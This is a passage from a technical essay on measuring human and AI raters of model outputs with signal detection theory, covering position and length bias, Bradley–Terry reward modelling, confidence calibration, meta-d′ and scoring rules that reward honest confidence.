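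People whose task is to compare seem to lean much less. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people two answers to a question about a short story, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, and counterbalanced the order. In this first series of experiments, people had a d′ of 1.36 when asked to find the AI's answer and 1.10 when asked to find the person's, with no systematic order bias in either task. GPT-4, doing the same tasks, favoured the first answer, with a c of −0.72 and −0.37. (Order also mattered when people judged debates about detective stories, discussed in a later section.)

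Training datasets give weaker evidence. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The mean was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, which they take as a sign of low position bias. The mean suggests little overall bias, but more than 6,400 people supplied the labels, and individual biases in opposite directions would cancel out.

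In an earlier dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from verdicts of "slightly better" (18.5% against 14.8%), as one would expect if raters settle near-ties by position. Another possible explanation, given in the paper, is that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. The raters' separate helpfulness scores favoured the second response by a similar margin, which either explanation would predict.

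The share of first choices measures order bias only if the better output is equally likely to be in either position. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, the correct answer was usually second, so the paper warns against reading its human results as position bias. If the correct answer came second in 80% of pairs, an unbiased rater who is right 80% of the time would choose the first option in only 32% of them.

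### Showing the same pair in both orders

A more direct test is to show a rater the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two judgements are independent, C, D and someone who guesses would give these results:

| | Guesser | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better output both times | 25% | 35% | 24% |
| Picks the worse output both times | 25% | 15% | 4% |
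| Picks the first position both times | 25% | 35% | 71% |
| Picks the second position both times | 25% | 15% | 1% |

Consistency is a poor measure of ability here. C and the guesser both stick with the same output half the time, while D, the most sensitive of the three, does so only 28% of the time. Switching isn't evidence of bias either, since the guesser switches half the time without favoring either position. Order bias appears as the difference between the last two rows, which can be calculated without gold labels. It equals H + F − 1, or 20 percentage points for C and 70 for D. Keeping only the consistent verdicts would make D 86% accurate and C 70%, but it would discard most of D's work.

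Tests of AI judges often swap the order of the two outputs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which AI models chose between texts written by people and by models. In the median run, reversing the order changed the choice on 40% of items. Random choice would change it on 50%, so the 40% figure alone doesn't show that the models favoured one position. In 18 of the runs, the models chose the model-written text at significantly different rates depending on whether it came first or second, which is stronger evidence of order bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve AI judges on average picked the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders for 4.2%.

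This test is harder to run on people, because they may remember the pair. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, swapped the order for AI judges but not for its human annotators, and left the human test as an open problem. To keep memory from affecting the result, a study can show each order to a different, randomly chosen half of the raters. This measures the group's average order bias, but not any individual's. To measure an individual's bias, a study can give that rater many different pairs with gold labels, randomise the order within each pair, and calculate H and F.

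### Raters in the Bradley–Terry model

The picture of two noisy impressions goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 as a model of comparative judgement. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with the similar logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With room for differences between raters and for order bias, it becomes

P(A chosen) = σ(β × quality difference + position term).

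The quality difference is A's quality minus B's. If a rater favours the first output, the position term is positive when A comes first and negative by the same amount when A comes second.

β plays the part of sensitivity. If A is better by one unit, a rater with a β of 0.5 and no order bias chooses A 62% of the time, and one with a β of 2 does so 88% of the time. At a β of zero, quality has no influence. The two curves nearly coincide if β × quality difference is about 1.2 × d′, but they part company at extreme rates. For D, the logistic version puts accuracy without order bias at 72%, compared with 69% under the normal model, so corrections for a large lean are only approximate.

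From a rater's choices, we can estimate only the product of the rater's sensitivity, β, and the difference in quality between the outputs. A rater who chooses A 62% of the time may have a low β, or the outputs may be nearly equal in quality. Comparing raters therefore requires having them judge the same pairs, or at least pairs of similar difficulty.

Reward models usually rest on a simpler version. As *HelpSteer2-Preference* sets out, standard training minimises

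−log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected response).

This gives all raters the same β and leaves out the position term. Randomising the order stops a rater's lean towards one position from favouring either model, but the lean still pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose β × quality difference is 1 and the position term is 2, about the size of D's. A wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. If the rater had no lean, A would win 73% of the time. A fit that ignores position would therefore estimate β × quality difference as 0.45 instead of 1. Chi and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model without a position term to their randomised votes, so their ranking of models should be fair, but the gaps between models are probably too small. A low β also shrinks the estimated gaps, and a later section covers how this affects training.

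β may also depend on what the rater is comparing. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Across the dataset, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the model scores predicted, relative to pairs of unrelated models.

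One explanation, from Thurstone's model, is that when two answers share most of their quirks, a rater's reactions to those quirks cancel out, which makes the comparison less noisy. Bakshi and colleagues suspect that reward models have a similar problem, since their training data often pair two answers from the same model. But the evidence on this is mixed, and users with different tastes could also produce the same pattern in the Arena votes.

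### Ties and slight preferences

If raters may call a tie, the scale of differences has two cutoffs, and raters call a tie when the difference falls between them. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1.10 and no order bias calls a tie whenever the difference is within half a standard deviation of zero. The rater then picks the better output in 61% of pairs, picks the worse one in 10% and calls a tie in 29%. Dropping the ties gives an apparent accuracy of 86% and a d′ of 1.52. Counting each tie as half right gives 75% and a d′ of 0.97.

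A better method is to count every tie as a choice of the second output. H is then 0.61 and F is 0.10, which gives the correct d′ of 1.10. Counting ties as choices of the first output gives the same d′, and the order bias is the average of the c values from the two counts. The method also works for graded scales, because each boundary, such as the one between "slightly better" and "better", has its own H and F. Bradley–Terry analyses can use Roger Davidson's extension, which gives ties their own probability.

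People differ greatly in where they draw these lines. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, annotators judged the two responses equally natural in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. The responses themselves are unlikely to have differed that much. Verdicts in *HelpSteer3-Preference* cluster around "better" in the three subsets labelled by one company's annotators and around zero in the subset labelled by another's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the second had easier prompts.

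Raters could not declare a tie in either HelpSteer dataset, a rule the earlier paper justifies as a way to stop them from avoiding a choice. Disagreement between raters can still produce a label of zero, and the researchers exclude those pairs from reward-model training. In the earlier dataset, they also kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and removed pairs with large disagreements. Together these steps raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. As with dropping ties, part of the gain comes from discarding hard cases, so it does not mean that raters could tell the responses apart that well.

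Strength labels can still be useful in training. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", their reward model's score on a standard benchmark rose from 91.5 to 92.7. This weighting treats each label as meaning the same thing to every rater, which is doubtful given the differences between annotator groups.

### Length as a bias or a preference

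Raters can also favor outputs with a particular feature, such as greater length. Unlike position in a random order, length may indicate quality, and readers may care about it for its own sake. A preference for longer answers is an error only to the extent that the extra length has no value to the people the model serves.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, participants tended to attribute longer answers to the AI. This was a good cue with GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. When GPT-4 was the rater, it also relied on length, but it picked the longer answer when asked to find the human one, which helps explain its d′ of −1.11 on that task. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, so length was a much less useful cue. Participants' d′ fell to 0.77 when they looked for the AI's answer and 0.27 when they looked for the person's.

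Whether people prefer longer or shorter responses varies with the setting. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and AI judges did so in 64.9%. But *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in chat-based programming, people preferred shorter explanations than AI judges did. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that on academic advice, people in the Reddit data tended to favour concise comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to favour longer ones.

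None of these figures shows that raters are making errors. If the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, a perfect rater will choose it in 60% of pairs. With gold labels, one can test for error by using the formulas for order bias and replacing "first" and "second" with "longer" and "shorter". A rater who picks the longer response in 80% of the pairs where it is better and 40% of the pairs where it is worse has a d′ of 0.77 and a c of −0.29. Even this preference for longer responses may be sensible if they are usually better in the rater's work, because length is then evidence of quality. One could test whether raters reward length itself by adding padding to a response and checking whether they like it more.

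## Confidence: calibration, and whether it separates right judgements from wrong ones

Raters can report how confident they are in each judgement. A developer could then send low-confidence judgements to a second rater, or give them less weight in training. This works only if the confidence reports are informative, which they can be in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a rater's right judgements from their wrong ones.

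A rater can be well calibrated without their confidence separating right judgements from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every wrong one. This person's confidence perfectly separates correct responses from errors, but it is badly calibrated, because responses given 99% confidence should almost always be correct and here they are all wrong.

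### Confidence in the answer and confidence in the verdict

A dataset may use the name "confidence" for either a rater's estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct or the rater's certainty in their own verdict, and confusing the two leads to serious mistakes. Suppose a rater sees ten flawed and ten sound answers, and gives each flawed one a 10% chance of being correct and each sound one a 90% chance. The ratings average 50%, although the rater was right every time and 90% sure of each verdict. An analyst who took the ratings for confidence in verdicts would wrongly conclude that the rater was badly underconfident.

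Raters can give either the probability that an answer is correct or their confidence in their own verdict. The probability should match the share of such answers that are correct according to the gold labels. If a rater's probabilities average 60% when only half the answers are correct, the rater is biased towards accepting answers, which is different from being overconfident. These probabilities also give an ordinary ROC curve, which can be used to measure sensitivity to flaws. Confidence in a verdict should match the share of such verdicts that are correct. Overconfidence and metacognitive sensitivity are properties of these confidence ratings.

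If a rater always gives the likelier verdict, the probability that the answer is correct converts easily into confidence in the verdict. A 20% chance that the answer is correct means 80% confidence in rejecting it. The conversion fails when one kind of error is worse than the other. A rater might reject a medical answer that has a 70% chance of being correct because accepting a wrong one would be dangerous. The rejection has only a 30% chance of matching the gold label, although the rater may be certain that rejecting was the right decision. Asking for the probability and the decision separately is safer in such tasks.

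The wording of the confidence question also matters. *I know that I know*, a study of how well people judge their own answers, found that correct "no" answers drew lower confidence than misses did. People may have rated how strong the signal seemed instead of how sure they were of their answer.

Researchers can check calibration only if raters state their confidence as probabilities. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a confidence rating of 4 means little outside the experiment, while a rating of 70% implies that 70% of the judgements given that rating should be correct. Measuring metacognitive sensitivity requires only that higher ratings mean more confidence.

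### Calibration curves and calibration error

Suppose a rater judges 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, does equally well on both, and gives one of three confidence levels with each verdict:

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 52 | 65% | −5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | +10 points |
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | +15 points |
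| All (mean 76.5%) | 200 | 142 | 71% | +5.5 points |

A calibration curve plots the share of judgements that are correct against stated confidence, and a perfectly calibrated rater's curve lies on the diagonal. This rater's curve is too flat, since accuracy rises by only 15 percentage points while confidence rises by 35.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 5.5 points. Fleming and Lau report that people in such studies are typically overconfident. Opposite errors can partly cancel in this figure, as they do here, where the rater is underconfident when saying 60% and overconfident when saying 80% or 95%.

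Expected calibration error (ECE), a standard measure for machine-learning models, keeps such errors from cancelling. The analyst groups judgements with similar confidence into bins, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgements in the bin. For this rater that gives

ECE = (80 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.095.

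ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the analyst puts the 60% and 80% judgements together, their mean confidence is 68.6% and their accuracy 67.1%, so the opposite errors nearly cancel and ECE falls to 0.055. Narrow bins inflate ECE because each holds few judgements. A perfectly calibrated rater who makes ten judgements at 70% confidence usually won't get exactly seven right, and the average gap from chance alone is about 11 percentage points. Because ECE uses absolute values, these gaps add up. ECE is therefore comparable between raters only if they made similar numbers of judgements and the analyst used the same bins.

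Confidence can have a perfect ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time and assigns 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16 if each confidence level has its own bin, but only Model B's confidence shows which answers to trust.

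### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Unlike ECE, it ranks model B above model A in Cacioli's example (0.074 against 0.090).

The score has three parts, which analysts can calculate by grouping judgements with the same stated confidence:

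Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

- Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). It is highest, at 0.25, when half the judgements are correct.
- Reliability is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share correct at that level. Despite the name, a lower value is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share correct at each level and overall accuracy. It is zero if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

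Suppose two people guess on yes-or-no items, half of which are flawed. One always says they are 50% confident, so they are off by 0.5 every time and their score is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The other always says they are 90% confident, so their squared error is 0.01 on the half they get right and 0.81 on the half they get wrong, which averages to a score of 0.41.

| Rater | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
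|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, always says 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Guesses, always says 90% | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.410 |
| Rater with three confidence levels | 0.206 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.213 |

The guesser who says 50% is perfectly calibrated and the other is badly overconfident, but neither can tell right judgements from wrong ones. The rater with three confidence levels has a little resolution, but poor calibration worsens their score by more than the resolution improves it. They would have scored slightly better (0.206) by saying 71% every time. An analyst could correct the calibration afterwards by replacing the stated 60%, 80% and 95% with the observed accuracies of 65%, 70% and 80%, which improves the score to 0.202. This kind of correction would not help either guesser tell right judgements from wrong ones.

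Resolution measures something different when raters give probabilities about the output rather than about their own verdicts. Suppose the same rater had instead given the probability that each answer was correct, using 5%, 20% and 40% for rejected answers and 60%, 80% and 95% for accepted ones, and had used matching levels (such as 5% and 95%) equally often. The Brier score would still be 0.213, but uncertainty would be 0.250 and resolution 0.048, twelve times as high. Most of that resolution comes from telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and very little from knowing which verdicts are wrong.

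Cacioli also points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) that the three parts do not correspond to sensitivity and bias. When raters rate their confidence in their verdicts, the uncertainty part depends on their accuracy, which depends on both d′ and the criterion. A rater can therefore improve their Brier score by judging easier outputs, without becoming more aware of their mistakes.

### The type 2 ROC curve

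Psychologists call judging the output the type 1 task and judging one's own verdict the type 2 task. These are unrelated to the type I and type II errors of statistics. The type 2 hit rate is the share of the rater's correct judgements that were made with high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong judgements that were made with high confidence.

If "high" means 95%, the rater with three confidence levels has a type 2 hit rate of 48/142, or 0.34, and a type 2 false-alarm rate of 12/58, or 0.21. If it means 80% or more, the rates are 0.63 and 0.52. The area under the type 2 ROC curve through these points is 0.58, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Both guessers have an area of 0.5.

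Fleming and Lau recommend the area over a simple correlation between confidence and correctness, because a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings can change the correlation. They also warn against calculating a "type 2 d′" from the two rates with the usual formula. That formula assumes that the evidence behind right and wrong judgements follows two normal curves with equal spread, which cannot be true if the evidence for flawed and sound outputs already follows such curves.

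But the area rises with ordinary sensitivity. In the extreme case of a rater who is guessing, the right judgements are flukes, and nothing in the rater's mind distinguishes them from the wrong ones. As d′ increases, fewer judgements are near-guesses. An ideal rater with a neutral criterion, whose confidence depends only on how far each impression falls from the line between accepting and rejecting, would get these results:

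| d′ | Accuracy | Area under the type 2 ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A reviewer of difficult code with an area of 0.66 may therefore be making perfect use of the available evidence, while a reviewer of easy code with an area of 0.75 may be wasting some of it. Fleming and Lau note that, for the same reason, we should expect people who are bad at a task to be worse at spotting their own mistakes. Kruger and Dunning found that the worst performers overrate themselves most, but participants in that research rated their performance as a whole. A single overall rating cannot separate a general tendency to be confident from an inability to notice errors, so researchers need a rating for each judgement to tell whether poor performers also lack insight for their level of skill.

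### How meta-d′ works

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposed a way to account for d′. Its measure, meta-d′, is the sensitivity an ideal rater would need to produce the real rater's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which is in the same units, gives a measure of efficiency called the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the verdicts, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence was lost.

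Their later chapter, *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014), sets out the fit in detail. For accept-or-reject judgements it goes as follows:

1. Calculate d′ and c from the verdicts alone.
2. For each verdict, count how often the rater used each confidence level when right and when wrong.
3. Imagine an ideal rater with a trial sensitivity *m*, and draw extra lines on both sides of the criterion to mark off the confidence levels. Three levels need two lines on each side. The further an impression falls from the criterion, the higher the confidence.
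4. Calculate how often this ideal rater would use each confidence level for each verdict when right and when wrong.
5. Multiply each count from step 2 by the logarithm of the matching probability from step 4, and add up the results. Adjust *m* and the confidence lines until the total is as high as possible, keeping the criterion in the same proportion to *m* as c is to d′.

The final value of *m* is meta-d′. In step 4, if *k* is the ideal rater's criterion and *t* is the line above which a rejection has high confidence, both measured from the midpoint between the curves, then

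P(high confidence, given a correct rejection) = Φ(*m*/2 − *t*) / Φ(*m*/2 − *k*)

P(high confidence, given a wrong rejection) = Φ(−*m*/2 − *t*) / Φ(−*m*/2 − *k*).

For example, if *m* is 2, *k* is 0 and *t* is 1, the ideal rater is highly confident in 59% of correct rejections and 14% of wrong ones. The formulas for acceptances mirror those for rejections.

The rater with three confidence levels has a d′ of 1.11. If their ratings follow the same pattern for rejections as for acceptances, the fit gives a meta-d′ of about 0.55 and an M-ratio of about 0.5. Even after 200 judgements, however, a 95% confidence interval for the M-ratio runs from roughly 0 to 1, so this rater may have no insight into which of their judgements are right, or may use the evidence perfectly.

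A low meta-d′/d′ ratio can have more than one cause. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 whose confidence was based on the same evidence as the decision, plus extra noise as large as the original noise. The fitted meta-d′ was 1.07. Fleming and Lau note that inconsistent use of the confidence scale also lowers meta-d′. The ratio can also exceed 1, because people may get more information after deciding. For example, a reviewer who clicks "accept" and then notices a bug can still report low confidence.

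Whether to use meta-d′ or the ratio meta-d′/d′ depends on the purpose. Suppose two raters both have a meta-d′ of 1, but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. Their confidence is equally good at picking out their errors, so meta-d′ suits a developer deciding which judgements to recheck. The rater with the lower d′ has the higher ratio because they make better use of limited evidence, which matters to a psychologist studying self-knowledge.

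The fit assumes that flawed and sound outputs have equal spread, which is doubtful for AI outputs. If flawed outputs vary more, a rater's confidence will separate right from wrong better for one verdict than for the other, and this can look like a difference in insight. Conversely, Maniscalco and Lau show that a real difference in insight between verdicts can look like unequal spread. An ROC slope based on confidence ratings, such as the one described in the section on accept-or-reject judgements, is therefore weaker evidence about spread than it seems. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, a web page with free code for the fit, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal spread unless researchers can estimate the spreads without confidence ratings, for instance by varying the payoffs.

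Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two verdicts. If people write their own answer to a question and rate their confidence in it, there is no separate verdict from which to calculate d′. Cacioli shows that forcing such data into the formula pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the quality of the confidence. The paper instead measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, as a fraction of the total uncertainty. For four language models answering trivia questions, the fraction ranged from 15% to 30%. For the rater with three confidence levels it is 1.6%, and about half of that is what chance would produce in 200 judgements. (Cacioli's figures already subtract the part due to chance.)

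### How far to trust the M-ratio

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found that the M-ratio depends somewhat on how well people do the task and how confident they generally are, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. Moving from the hardest to the easiest items raised the type 2 area by 2.29 standard deviations on average and lowered the M-ratio by 0.18. The M-ratio's correction for performance therefore removes most of the dependence but slightly overshoots. Recoding ratings to make participants look more confident than they were raised the M-ratio by 0.27 standard deviations. Response bias had no clear effect, but only ten participants contributed to that test.

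These effects are small enough to ignore in many comparisons. Low sensitivity is a bigger problem, because the M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′. Suppose a rater with an estimated meta-d′ of 0.3 gets 102 of 200 balanced judgements right. Their d′ is about 0.05, so their M-ratio is about 6. With 98 right, their d′ would be about −0.05 and their M-ratio about −6. A difference of four judgements changes the rater's apparent insight from extremely good to extremely bad, and neither ratio is meaningful.

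Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found extreme M-ratios even among people who were clearly not guessing. In a collection of confidence studies, 2.4% of participants with at least 400 judgements and a d′ above 0.5 had a negative M-ratio, and 4% had one above 1.5. In simulations with moderately noisy confidence ratings, the M-ratio also fell towards zero as d′ did, although the noise stayed the same. A low M-ratio in a rater with a low d′ is therefore weak evidence that their self-knowledge is worse than other raters'.

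In the same simulations, M-ratio estimates from two sessions of 400 to 600 judgements each correlated at about 0.8 when people were right 80% of the time, but at only about 0.4 when they were right 60% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it took around 1,000 judgements to reach a correlation of 0.6. If each judgement takes ten minutes, as in the programming task of Wen and colleagues, 1,000 judgements take 167 hours. In real data, Rahnev found that estimates from odd and even trials agreed well once each used at least 100 trials, but estimates from different days agreed poorly even with 400 judgements a day (an intraclass correlation of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). The M-ratio may therefore describe a rater's work on one day without being a stable trait of the person.

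Mixing easy and hard items can inflate the M-ratio, as Guggenmos also warns. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time on short answers and always says "sure" for them, but is right 55% of the time on long answers and always says "unsure". Within either group, the rater's confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. Yet in an equal mix of the two, with no response bias, d′ is 1.35, meta-d′ is about 2.45 and the M-ratio is 1.8. The confidence is still useful for deciding what to recheck, but it reflects knowledge of which items are hard, not insight into particular judgements. AI outputs nearly always vary in difficulty, so analysts should compare M-ratios only between raters who judged the same items, and ideally at each level of difficulty.

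One remedy is to subtract d′ from meta-d′, which avoids dividing by a small number, but Rahnev and Guggenmos both found that the difference depends much more on task performance than the ratio does. Another is *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017), which fits meta-d′ with a multilevel (hierarchical) model, like those for d′ in the section on accept-or-reject judgements. It suits comparisons between groups, such as experts and novices. In Guggenmos's analysis, however, the hierarchical M-ratio depended more on d′ than the ordinary M-ratio did. The design of the rating form may also matter. The M-ratio was more reliable in studies where people gave their verdict and confidence in a single response than in those that asked for confidence afterwards (average correlations of 0.83 and 0.51).

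In *metasignal*, Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026) provide free software for all 17 measures and likewise warn that ratios become unstable when the denominator is near zero. For most raters of AI outputs, the type 2 area, reported alongside d′, will be more dependable than the M-ratio.

All of these measures also depend on the gold labels, as Cacioli's results illustrate. In the earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, confidence separated right from wrong answers better for Mistral than for Llama 3 Instruct, with type 2 areas of 0.855 and 0.831. But the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, the areas were 0.792 for Mistral and 0.833 for Llama, reversing their order. The same could happen with human raters if the gold labels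 were less accurate for the kinds of output that some of them judged.

### Paying raters to report honest confidence

Raters may misreport their confidence because they want to look competent or because the payment scheme makes exaggeration profitable. Suppose a rater earns their stated confidence, in dollars, when right and one dollar minus that confidence when wrong. A rater who believes they have a 70% chance of being right then expects to earn 58 cents by saying 70% and 70 cents by saying 100%.

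A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to do best by stating what they believe. The Brier score is one, known in this role as the quadratic rule. If a rater believes their chance of being right is *p* and reports *r*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The rater can change only the first term, which is zero when *r* equals *p*.

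The logarithmic rule charges −ln *r* when the rater is right and −ln(1 − *r*) when wrong. The expected penalty is −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope with respect to *r* is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*) − *p*/*r*, which is zero only at *r* = *p*, so honesty again costs least. For a rater whose true belief is 70%, the options compare as follows:

| Reported confidence | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected payment under the naive scheme |
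|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | $0.50 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 | $0.58 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 | $0.66 |
| 100% | 0.300 | unlimited | $0.70 |

The two rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme reports. Someone who says 99% and is wrong loses 0.98 under the quadratic rule, not much more than the 0.81 for saying 90%. Under the logarithmic rule the loss doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, and it grows without limit as the report approaches 100%. The logarithmic rule therefore suits tasks where false certainty is dangerous, but one confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good judgements, so a practical scheme has to limit reports to a range such as 1% to 99%. A debate study covered in a later section ranked its judges by logarithmic score and paid them by rank, which can give judges a reason to gamble on an extreme report for a chance at a top place.

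Proper scoring rules penalise small exaggerations very little. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who is 70% confident but reports 80% raises their expected penalty by only 0.01, or one cent if a dollar is at stake. Risk-averse raters may also report confidence closer to 50%, because the quadratic penalty there is 0.25 whether they are right or wrong. Paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize avoids this in theory, since a rater who wants the prize should try to collect as many tickets as possible. The developer also needs gold labels to calculate the score, but labelling a random subset of items is enough if raters can't tell which ones are labelled.

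Many rating forms offer "unsure" in place of a probability, and then the payment for that option determines what it means. Suppose a correct verdict pays $2, a wrong one pays nothing and "unsure" pays $0.50. A rater with no idea can expect $1 from flipping a coin, so they should never say "unsure", and their coin flips enter the dataset as firm verdicts. In general, a rater who maximises expected pay chooses "unsure" only when their chance of being right is below

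(pay for "unsure" − pay for wrong) / (pay for right − pay for wrong).

In this example the threshold is 25%, but in a choice between two verdicts the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance, so no judgement would fall below the threshold. At $1.40 the threshold would be 70%, and "unsure" would cover everything from pure guesses to mild preferences. If the form has a full confidence scale but pays poorly for the midpoint, raters who are guessing will report 60% or 75% instead, and the payments will make them look overconfident on a calibration curve. One RLHF study covered later discouraged "unsure" through its payments, so its raters' reported confidence may overstate what they felt.

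## How to tell that a rater is confident but guessing

Guessing does little harm when the rater reports 50% confidence, because a developer can discard those verdicts, but a rater who guesses and reports 85% looks like one of the surest people on the project.

It is easy to make people confident when they are guessing. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were confident when making nearly impossible discriminations. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) followed this up in *A Little Learning* with tasks they believed nobody could do. In one, people looked at price charts and predicted whether each of 12 stocks had risen or fallen over the following month. For each answer, they gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. Beforehand, one group studied examples with the correct answers, and another studied the same examples without them.

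| Task | Accuracy, answers shown | Mean confidence, answers shown | Accuracy, no answers | Mean confidence, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American or European handwriting | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Malignant or benign ulcers | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Stocks | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse racing | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |
| Children's drawings | 54.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 67.7% |
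| Children's drawings, with discouraging instructions | 57.7% | 63.1% | 45.6% | 62.7% |

When people judged stocks, horses and drawings, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 to 26 percentage points. That range excludes people who were told that the drawings task was virtually impossible. Telling them this lowered their confidence by only 4 or 5 points. Fischhoff and Slovic's explanation is that even slight familiarity with a task gives people many ideas about how to do it, and they assume these ideas are right without testing them.

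In the handwriting study, the researchers chose specimens that a sample of students had identified at about chance level, and expected no one to learn to tell them apart. After five minutes with ten labelled specimens, people got 77% right, and their confidence matched their accuracy. "Guessing" therefore describes how a rater performs on certain items at a certain time, and a little training may be enough to change it.

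These are group averages. Someone who gets 6 of 12 stocks right could have a true accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, so finding out whether an individual rater is guessing takes a longer test.

### Testing one rater

The test needs gold labels (a later section covers methods that do without them). It goes as follows:

1. Choose items from every subject and level of difficulty that the rater will meet at work. Set the difficulty beforehand, from other people's results or from the kind of flaw, and balance the correct answers so that a fixed habit earns 50%.
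2. For each item, collect a verdict and the rater's probability that the verdict is right. Give no feedback until the end, since feedback is training.
3. Calculate d′, mean confidence, accuracy and the type 2 area, both overall and within each subject and difficulty level.
4. Put a confidence interval around each figure, and only then classify the rater.

The number of different items matters as well as the number of judgements. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, warn that a study with only a few items may happen to include mostly deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and good calibration is impossible on such a set.

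| Case | d′ | Mean confidence | Type 2 area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing and unsure | Near 0 | Near 50% | Near 0.5 |
| Guessing and confident | Near 0 | Well above 50% | Near 0.5 |
| Systematically misled | Clearly negative | Any | Any |
| Able but unaware of errors | Clearly positive | Any | Near 0.5 |
| Able and aware of errors | Clearly positive | Any | Near the ideal for that accuracy |

A rater who gets 80 of 200 pairs right has an accuracy interval of about 33% to 47%, which is clearly below chance. Either wrong gold labels or convincing wrong answers can cause this, so the labels are the first thing to check.

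Raters who are accurate but can't tell which of their answers are wrong may be common among specialists. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* tested people in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and found that experts were less overconfident than nonexperts and more confident when they were right. But experts were at least as confident as nonexperts when they were wrong, and their resolution, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was about as low. A developer can use such a rater's labels but gains little by sending the low-confidence ones to someone else.

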